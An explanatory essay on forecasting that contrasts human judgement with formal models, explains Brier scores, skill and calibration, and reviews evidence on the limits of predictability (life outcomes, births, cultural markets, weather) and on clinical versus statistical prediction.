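# Judgement, formal models and specification choices in forecasting

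## Intuition, explicit models and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting means stating what will happen, or how likely it is, before anyone can know. Judgement, or intuition, means reaching the forecast in the head, without a written rule that another person could rerun to get the same number. An explicit model is such a rule, written as a formula, table or program that turns inputs into a forecast. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) drew much the same distinction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, contrasting equations, graphs and tables with a conclusion "reached (somehow)" by a human judge.

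Most forecasts fall somewhere between these two ends. A shopkeeper might think over whether her sales will rise next month and put the chance at 70%. That is pure judgement, and it may draw on a great deal of knowledge, but nobody else could retrace her reasoning.

She can also forecast by counting past cases. Suppose sales rose in 33 of the last 60 months. Those 60 months are her reference class, the set of past cases she judges similar to the present one, and the base rate is 33 out of 60, or 55%. A bus stop has just opened outside the door, so she raises her forecast to 60%. She calculated the base rate, but she used judgement to add the five points and to choose the reference class. Next month is May, and if she had counted only the last five Mays, she might have found four rises and started from 80%.

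Or she can break the question into parts, which forecasters call a decomposition. Sales are the number of visitors, times the share who buy, times the average amount they spend. This month those were 4,000 visitors, 25% and £20, which makes £20,000. For next month she guesses 4,200 visitors, 24% and £20.50, which makes £20,664, or £664 more. The multiplication is explicit, but all three inputs are guesses, and to turn the predicted rise into a probability she also has to guess how wrong they might be.

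Finally, her accountant can run a regression, a formula whose weights a computer fits to past data. Next month's sales might equal a constant, plus a weight times this month's sales, plus another weight times advertising spending, plus an amount for months with a public holiday. The computer picks the weights that would have given the smallest total squared error over the past 60 months. Anyone with the same data and formula will get the same forecast.

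### The judgement inside a model

The regression still depends on judgement, even though it sits at the formal end of the range. Before the computer could fit anything, the accountant had to settle the specification, the set of choices that define a model. He had to decide whether to measure sales in pounds or in items, and whether to compare them with last month or with the same month last year. He had to choose the data and the period, including whether to keep the months when roadworks closed the street. He also had to choose the predictors, which are the model's inputs, and the functional form, which is the shape of the relation between inputs and outcome. A straight line implies that the tenth £100 of advertising brings in as much as the first, while a curve that flattens out implies that it brings in less, and sixty months of data may not be enough to tell the two apart.

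*Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes judgement as "permeating all aspects of the forecasting process", including the choice of data, variables and procedures. Judgement has been part of the formal prediction of human behaviour from the start. Grove and Meehl describe a study of 3,000 paroled offenders by the sociologist Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. His model was an unweighted tally of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences. A clerk could have done the counting, but experts had decided which factors were favourable. Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy relied on judgement more heavily. Wittman set the weights on its 30 variables by judgement, and some of the variables were themselves impressions, such as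 whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic". Although both models relied on opinion, they were explicit in the sense used here, since the same inputs gave the same output.

Current practice similarly combines formal methods with judgement. OTexts' *Key principles*, part of an online forecasting textbook, describes how one government forecasts its spending on medicines. It calculates from departmental data, uses judgement to forecast the effects of newly listed medicines and new policies, and then adjusts the results by judgement. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) describes adjusting a formal forecast by hand as common. The review *Forecasting* (2020) considers it likely that people choose between candidate models by judgement much more often than by an automatic criterion.

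This makes the share of judgement in a forecast hard to measure. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, defines it as the gap between a forecaster's published number and a mechanical baseline. Outsiders can rarely see each forecaster's baseline, so he has to assume they all used the same one, which he admits is a strong assumption. The measure also misses any judgement that went into building the baseline, which may matter a good deal. For example, the forecaster Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future*, got 16.1% from one decomposition and 1.7% from another when she estimated the same risk of catastrophe from AI.

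### Scoring a probability

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score usually used to compare these methods when their forecasts are probabilities. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where he worried about forecasters "playing the system" by issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the shopkeeper gives a 75% chance of a rise and sales do rise, her score for that question is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If sales fall, it is (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625, nine times as much. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*).

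Two versions of the Brier score appear in the literature. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "it does not happen". The 75% forecast that comes true then scores 0.0625 + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, and the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of a geopolitical forecasting tournament by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, uses this version. Meteorologists mostly use the 0-to-1 version. For yes-or-no questions, Brier's original score is exactly double the 0-to-1 score, so 0.20 is mediocre on the 0-to-1 scale but good on the 0-to-2 scale.

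In September 2022 Hickman estimated the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed the ways he might leave the post, gave each a small probability, and calculated a 72% chance that none would happen. The crowd on the same forecasting platform gave 94%. He stayed, so on the 0-to-1 scale the crowd scored 0.0036 and Hickman 0.0784. The problem was in her inputs, not her arithmetic. She could keep adding to the list, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. As she notes, one forecast is not enough to judge a forecaster.

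The score does what Brier wanted because of its square. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is 75%, reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, while rounding up to 100% to look decisive raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), does not depend on her report, so it remains even for a forecaster who knows the exact chance.

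### Skill and calibration

A raw Brier score mixes how good the forecaster is with how hard the questions are. An event that happens one time in a hundred makes everyone look brilliant: always answering 1% gives an average score of about 0.01, with no insight into any single case. Skill corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (score of the forecast ÷ score of the baseline).

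A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it was no better than the baseline, and a negative number means it was worse than the baseline.

Brier's paper scores ten actual forecasts of rain at 0.19 on his 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Measured against that baseline, skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times out of ten. If the baseline is instead a long-run rate of 20%, a figure Brier also tries, it scores 0.44 and skill rises to 0.57. Against a baseline of always saying 50%, skill is 0.62. The choice of baseline is therefore another decision someone has to make, and a claim of "skill" means little unless the baseline is named. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization,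 also warns that skill scores are unstable on small data sets, so these ten forecasts serve mainly to illustrate the arithmetic.

Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, the events she gives 20% about 20%, and so on. To check this, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability and compares the probability in each bin with how often the events happened. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. It rained more often when the forecasts were higher, so the forecasters had some ability to tell when rain was likely, but their probabilities were too high, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale.

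Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If sales continue to rise in 55% of months, a shopkeeper who forecasts a 55% chance of a rise every month will be close to perfectly calibrated, but she will have no skill against the base rate. A useful forecaster also tends to give higher probabilities to months when sales rise than to months when they don't.

When the forecast is a quantity, such as sales in pounds, the counterpart of skill is R² on holdout data, meaning cases that the modeller keeps back while building the model and uses only to test it:

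holdout R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecast ÷ sum of squared errors from always predicting the average of the training data).

Again, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the baseline. Holding back some data matters because a formula can fit the past by accident. *Predicting Fear Extinction in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a study of how well patients unlearn a fear response, gives an extreme example. For the late stage of unlearning, ordinary regression had an R² of 0.14 on the training sample and −0.61 on the holdout sample, far worse than predicting the average for everybody. With the same patients and outcome, three versions of regression that pull the weights towards zero scored 0.28 or 0.29 in training and between 0.25 and 0.29 on the holdout sample.

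### Where the error comes from

Why ordinary regression collapsed, and why no method came near 1, are two different questions, and a standard result in statistics separates them. For a forecast of a quantity, measured on new cases,

expected squared error = irreducible error + squared bias + variance.

The shop's regression gives the same forecast for all months with the same advertising, the same holidays and the same sales the month before, but sales in those months will still differ. The best possible forecast from those predictors is the average sales across such months, and the scatter around that average is the irreducible error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, stress that no new method of learning from the data can reduce this error, which shrinks only if the task changes.

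Bias is the gap between that best forecast and the average forecast the method would give if the accountant could repeat the exercise on many fresh samples of months. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will be off in the same direction every time. Variance is how much the forecast would vary from one sample to the next. It is high with twenty predictors and sixty months of data, because the fitted weights follow accidents in those particular months. More flexible models can therefore forecast worse, and *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* gives this explanation for people's rules of thumb as well as for statistical models. Lundberg and colleagues call bias and variance together "learning error".

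Suppose sales in months with the same predictor values vary with a standard deviation of £1,500, the regression's forecasts are too low by £600 on average, and they vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of £800. The expected squared error, in squared thousands of pounds, is 2.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 3.25, and its square root gives a typical error of about £1,800. If the accountant removed all the bias and variance, the typical error would still be £1,500. If the variance of sales around their long-run average is 5 on the same scale, the regression has an expected R² of 0.35, and no method that uses the same predictors can exceed 0.55.

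All of this applies whether or not a computer made the forecast. Lundberg and colleagues apply their version to human experts, algorithms and any mixture of the two. In human forecasts, variance means different answers to the same question from the same information, which psychologists call noise. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* measured it directly by showing all participants the same sequences of observations and comparing their estimates with the ideal ones. The average gap gave the bias, and the spread between people gave the variance. *Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, adds a term for how much valid information forecasters extract from the world.

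Judgement can make its most distinctive contribution by reducing that last term, the irreducible error. An explicit model can reduce variance, through more data or a simpler form, and it always gives the same answer to the same inputs. It can also reduce bias if someone chooses a form close to the truth. But the regression has no variable for roadworks, and the shopkeeper has read the notice that the council will dig up the street in May. When she uses that information, she changes which months count as similar, and some of the error that was irreducible for the accountant becomes reducible. However, Lundberg and colleagues point out that each added predictor may lower the irreducible error while raising the learning error, since the same number of past cases now has to support more estimates. A person who adds information may also add her own bias and noise.

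Neither of them can reduce the error caused by later events that could not be predicted from information available at the time of the forecast, such as a burst pipe on the second Saturday of the month. The size of this error varies by task. Where it is large, two forecasters can choose different specifications, publish quite different numbers and be about equally wrong.

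## Working out how predictable the outcome is

Where irreducible error is large, a better method improves accuracy only slightly, so it helps to estimate the ceiling on accuracy before building anything. Suppose half of a set of events have a true probability of 60% and the other half 40%, and a perfect forecaster knows which are which. Her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on every question, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. Her skill is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.25, or 4%, and no expert or model can do better in the long run. If she turned her forecasts into yes-or-no calls, she would be right 60% of the time, which sounds more impressive than 4%. It would still take several hundred questions to tell her apart from someone who always says 50%.

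For any mix of true probabilities with base rate *b*,

highest possible skill = variance of the true probabilities ÷ [*b*(1 − *b*)].

This follows because a perfect forecaster's expected score, *p*(1 − *p*), averages *b*(1 − *b*) minus the variance of the true probabilities. In the example, every probability is 0.1 from the base rate of 50%, so the variance is 0.01 and the ceiling is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. With probabilities of 80% and 20% the ceiling rises to 36%, and with 95% and 5% it reaches 81%. The ceiling is low if the events all have similar chances.

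Nobody can observe true probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling on forecast accuracy indirectly, for example by setting many teams the same task or by running the same events more than once.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a contest that used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The study's staff had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.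 Teams had to predict the same outcomes for the remaining families, and the organisers scored the final entries on holdout data.

In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them made with machine learning. The best holdout R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The exact range was 0.03 to 0.23 (Salganik and Edin's 2024 slides, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). The organisers fitted a benchmark regression with four predictors. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This benchmark did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

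For the yes-or-no outcomes, the Challenge's R² is a Brier skill score measured against the base rate, as shown by the formula in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue, Rahal and colleagues, 2025). The best teams therefore did about as well on eviction, job loss and job training as the perfect forecaster does on the 60/40 events. About 6% of the families had been evicted. At that base rate, a perfect forecaster would have a skill of 5% if the families' true risks had a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

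The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were similar. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and averaging the entries improved accuracy very little. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. All the teams predicted well for many families and poorly for the same few, mostly those where the child had unusually high or low grades or where an eviction or job loss occurred.

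The forecasts agreed with one another because the outcomes were hard to predict. If a well-calibrated forecast has an R² of 0.05, its variance across families is only a twentieth of the variance of the outcomes. Competent forecasts then all stay close to the average, and so close to one another. Their agreement does not show why predictability was low, but it does show that the choice of method hardly affected accuracy here. In some other tasks, analysts with the same data reach very different answers.

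### Chance or missing information

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below what the best algorithm had predicted. The lead interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grades.

Bella had a happy early childhood, and the algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she reported 1.50. After the last survey at age nine, her father had died and her mother had become depressed and withdrawn. For Charles, the algorithm predicted 3.15, but he reported 1.75. In the one term that counted, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop to it. Both children's circumstances changed after age nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded the changes.

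In other cases the information existed but the study had not collected it. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents later took in both Lola and her mother. The survey had not measured this kind of support, and Lola's average of 3.75 was well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The algorithm could not distinguish her from children with much milder troubles. Its prediction was 2.71, but she reported an average of 1.25.

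Lundberg and colleagues count all four cases as irreducible error, but they expect the learning error to be large as well. Even with the data cut to 1,000 predictors and interactions limited to pairs, a regression would have 500,500 weights to estimate, and the teams knew the grades of just 2,121 children. However, the interviews don't reveal how much of the total error is irreducible and how much is learning error. They are also open to hindsight, since a long conversation will turn up some explanation for almost any surprising grade, and plenty of children lose a parent and keep up at school. It seems more telling that the interviewers found no short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

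In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to how researchers use the word "irreducible". In their view, an error is irreducible only relative to the information somebody holds. Better questions would have reduced the errors for Lola and Hennessey. Yan and Rahal reserve the word for the error that would remain with perfect measurement and a perfect model. They add that nobody can measure this remainder, because nobody knows what data people will be able to collect in future.

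The dispute is partly about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues also say that irreducible error changes when the task changes. But it affects how to interpret a low score. Yan and Rahal are right that the best result so far shows only a minimum for the ceiling on predictability, which could be far higher. For someone who has to forecast now, though, the relevant ceiling is the one set by the data available now.

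### Births in the Dutch registers

Yan and Rahal point to administrative records and newer forms of AI as routes to higher accuracy. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, tested both in a contest with 147 researchers. The researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one part, 41 teams used a detailed survey and could train on 987 people with known outcomes. In the other, 12 teams used government registers on family, work, taxes and housing, and could train on about four million people. One of these teams trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of life events. Another team fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written out as text.

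The organisers scored the entries by F1, on which a perfect score is 1. The best register model scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it identified had one. F1 combines these two shares. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, a well-established method, and the transformer and the language model both scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey, which favours it in this comparison, but the register model did no better when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people.

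The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and when. A regression using only that answer scored 0.64, higher than most of the survey entries. By contrast, training the register model on more than about 100,000 people barely improved it.

Unlike in the Fragile Families Challenge, the best models scored about three times as high as a simple demographic benchmark. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring. The benchmark predicted a birth only when the estimated chance was above 50%, while several teams tuned their cut-off to raise F1. With a base rate of 15%, a 50% cut-off will miss many births. In other respects the two contests look alike. Combining the top models brought no gain, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

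Sivak and colleagues then used biology to estimate an upper limit on how well births could be predicted. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determined how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. A model given each person's age, partnership and intentions had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 when the simulation matched the survey, and 0.88 to 0.96 when it matched the registers, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

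This ceiling is probably too high, because the simulated people never changed their minds or lost a job or a partner. On the other hand, better medical data might one day make it possible to predict some of what the simulation treats as luck. Even so, the gap between 0.76 and 0.86 is a reason not to treat agreement among teams as proof that they have reached the limit, since they may only have exhausted the data they share.

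### Running the same events more than once

A person's life happens only once, so nobody can see how else it might have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in an online experiment called Music Lab by running the same market several times. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned them at random to separate "worlds". In one world, visitors couldn't see what others had chosen, so the downloads there gave a measure of each song's appeal. In eight others, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

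All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors were assigned to them at random. When a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference came from luck in the early downloads, which later visitors copied. A song's success varied more between worlds when people could see the download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. A forecaster who knew exactly how appealing each song was would still have made large errors.

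*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) combined a real forecasting task with a simulated one. The real task was to predict how many times users would share a tweet, using only what was known before it began to spread. With 852 million tweets, the best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 for a subset with complete information. One predictor, the average number of shares the poster's past tweets had received, did almost as well on its own. Models that used only the content of the tweet had an R² below 0.05.

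They then simulated a network of seven million users in which each message had a fixed chance of passing from one user to the next. For every combination of starting user and infectiousness they ran 1,000 cascades. Those 1,000 runs had identical starting points, so any differences between them were pure chance, and the ceiling is

highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance among identical runs ÷ variance of all cascades).

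With settings that resembled Twitter and every message equally infectious, the ceiling was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from message to message, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew the exact value for each one. Martin and colleagues suggest this is because more infectious messages sometimes set off very large cascades, whose size is especially hard to predict. The ceiling also fell when the forecaster's knowledge was imperfect, dropping from 0.8 to below 0.6 in one set of runs as the error in the estimate of infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

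On these figures, the 0.48 achieved with real tweets may be close to the maximum possible. But the simulated network is much simpler than Twitter, and changing one setting changed the simulated maximum by a third. That maximum therefore also depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the settings.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

For weather, the limit on predictability is a horizon, the number of days after which a forecast is no better than the average for the season. Lorenz (1969) argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that a system can follow fixed laws and still have such a horizon. In simpler chaotic systems, small errors double at a steady rate, so each time observers halve their measurement error, they can forecast one doubling time further ahead. With enough effort, they could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

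The atmosphere has motion on many scales, from gusts to weather systems that span a continent. In Lorenz's account, errors double faster on the smaller scales and then spread to the larger ones. *Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (2019) explains that refining the resolution of the observations and the model from 10 km to 5 km therefore extends the forecast horizon only a little, and going on to 2.5 km adds even less. If the first step added one day and each later step added half as much as the one before, even infinitely fine resolution would add only two days in total.

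Meteorologists widely accept this theory, but the model behind it is more controversial. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, by Rotunno and Snyder (2008), the main objection is that Lorenz combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not suit them.

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the usual figure of two weeks to a 1960s estimate that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days. Later estimates are somewhat longer. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites one of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's, and others of 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.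 For averages of many forecasts, it cites about 23 days. Most of these figures come from experiments inside a model, so they depend on how well the model reproduces error growth in the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit against real weather with GraphCast, an AI model trained on decades of weather records. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 forecasts that they tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They conclude that a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month from the right starting conditions.

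They could find those conditions only because they already knew the later weather, and the adjustments may have made up for faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the observations. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, a follow-up, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, with similar gains. A good fit in hindsight therefore cannot show whether the observations or the model were wrong.

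AI weather models may also be poor guides to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because most of them lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps remained skilful for 9.3 days, but tiny errors grew slowly in it. In the version with one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days.

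Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is that the training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn how these motions typically affect large weather systems without picking up the errors that come with them. The team also trained a model to run backwards, and it reconstructed past weather with some skill for 6.5 days, even though small errors should grow very quickly when the physics runs in reverse. There is less evidence from AI models that produce many forecasts at once. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them, but for only one starting date. Three started with so much small-scale spread that no further growth was to be expected. The fourth started with far less, but its spread did not grow.

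Vonich and Hakim interpret the slow growth of errors differently. If a model without rapid error growth can follow real weather for a month, small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, and the atmosphere may be more predictable than Lorenz thought. To settle this, someone would have to find the starting conditions for such a forecast in advance, from observations alone. Nobody has done so yet, and two weeks remains a reasonable planning limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

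## Choosing between an expert's judgement and a formula

Once a forecaster has some idea of how predictable the outcome is, she must decide whether an expert or a formula should combine the information. The psychologist Paul Meehl began the systematic comparison of the two in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians, mostly psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical rules about the same people. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence and reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

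*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of later studies of human health and behaviour, found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. Kahneman and Klein report that the formal method did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. Grove and Meehl describe the formal method as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one, which fits 128 of the studies. However, the clinicians also equalled or beat the formal method in 73 of them, or 54%. The formal method's advantage was largest for outcomes such as college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

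Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about counselling in 2006, as Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) note in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. Their meta-analysis covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than practitioners. The advantage varied with the type of prediction, the formula and the amount of information available.

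### How a model of the expert can beat the expert

The usual explanation for these results is that the same person may judge the same case differently when bored, tired, ill or distracted. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to remove much of this inconsistency without using the true outcomes.

Goldberg reanalysed the ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had each made of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had used the 11 scores in each patient's personality-test profile to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, a technique known in this field as bootstrapping. He then compared the psychologists and their models with the patients' actual diagnoses.

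The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical model's correlation was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the other nine tenths, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

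A formula that copies an expert's rule can predict better than the expert because it leaves out the random variation in her judgements. Suppose a psychologist applies her own rule to patients' scores, but her mood randomly raises or lowers each rating. Across patients, the rule alone would produce ratings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the random part has a standard deviation of 1.5. The two parts are unrelated, so their variances add up to 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and her actual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5. The random part adds spread but no information about the diagnoses, so it multiplies the ratings' correlation with the diagnoses by 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the rule alone would have reached a correlation of 0.40, her ratings reach only 0.32.

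A regression can recover most of the expert's rule from her ratings. Her random errors are unrelated to the test scores, so over hundreds of patients they largely cancel out and barely affect the weights. The formula gives the same rating to any two patients with the same scores, and its correlation with the diagnoses is close to 0.40.

The formula can also lose something. A psychologist may have noticed that two scores matter only in combination, which a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg's equations allow for both effects:

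judge's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

model's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ measures how closely a second weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings. *G* is the correlation between the two sums. *C* is the correlation between what the first sum leaves unexplained in the diagnosis and what the second leaves unexplained in the ratings.

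For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge's accuracy is that figure multiplied by 0.77, or 0.24, plus about 0.05 from the second term. Compared with the judge, the model was about 0.07 more accurate because it was consistent, and about 0.05 less accurate because a weighted sum cannot capture some valid patterns.

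But inconsistency explains only part of the gap between people and formulas. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses. The models of the psychologists fell well short of that because they used the psychologists' weights, including the mistaken ones. In this task, poor weights reduced the typical psychologist's accuracy more than inconsistency did. A formula that simply added three of the scores and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists.

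Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical model. Fitting a model to the average lowered this to 0.33, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error and the model then lost some of the valid patterns. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

Bootstrapping has had mixed success elsewhere. Kaufmann and Wittmann examined 52 tasks from 35 studies, and by their count the model beat the judge in 42. But their figures for the individual tasks, rounded to two decimals, show a gain in 35, no difference in six and a loss in 11. On average the model raised the correlation by 0.12 for novices but by only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. The models did not improve on meteorologists' and students' forecasts of temperature and rainfall, as one would expect, since these forecasters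 were already very consistent. Clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from summaries of inkblot tests beat their own models by 0.14 to 0.17.

### Evidence from medicine

Formulas have less of an advantage in newer medical studies that compare doctors with published models. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies of prognosis (predictions of how a patient's illness will turn out). Most of the studies measured discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to the patients who go on to have the outcome. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians.

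In the newer of two reviews, 58 of 124 direct comparisons showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the formula and 35 favoured the clinician. Ties were about as common in the older review, a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, but there the formula won 63 of the 71 comparisons that were not ties.

This is weak evidence that doctors are as good as models, since 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, and the 124 comparisons came from only 29 studies. Four studies also compared calibration, and the models were better calibrated. Like the rain forecasters in Brier's paper, doctors may rank cases fairly well but still give probabilities that are too high.

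*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons of prediction rules with clinicians' judgement, covering 13 medical conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the clinicians missed similar shares of the patients who had the disease, and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons, and raised fewer false alarms in only two of those eight. In the remaining two comparisons, the rule missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

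Sanders and colleagues think that most differences between rules and clinicians come from different thresholds. A doctor who would rather order ten unnecessary scans than miss one blood clot will call more patients ill than a rule with a higher threshold. She will miss fewer clots and raise more false alarms, even if she and the rule rank the patients identically. In a study that counts only the share of correct answers, those false alarms would lower her score, even though she accepts them to avoid missing clots. Thresholds cannot explain the near tie in prognosis, though, because the AUC does not depend on them.

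Doctors and nurses at the bedside also have information that no rule contains. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but interviews about particular cases revealed a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A rule based on the textbooks of the time would have left these out. But Meehl's clinicians also had information that the formulas lacked, and they still did worse, so extra information is not enough unless the expert has learned which parts matter.

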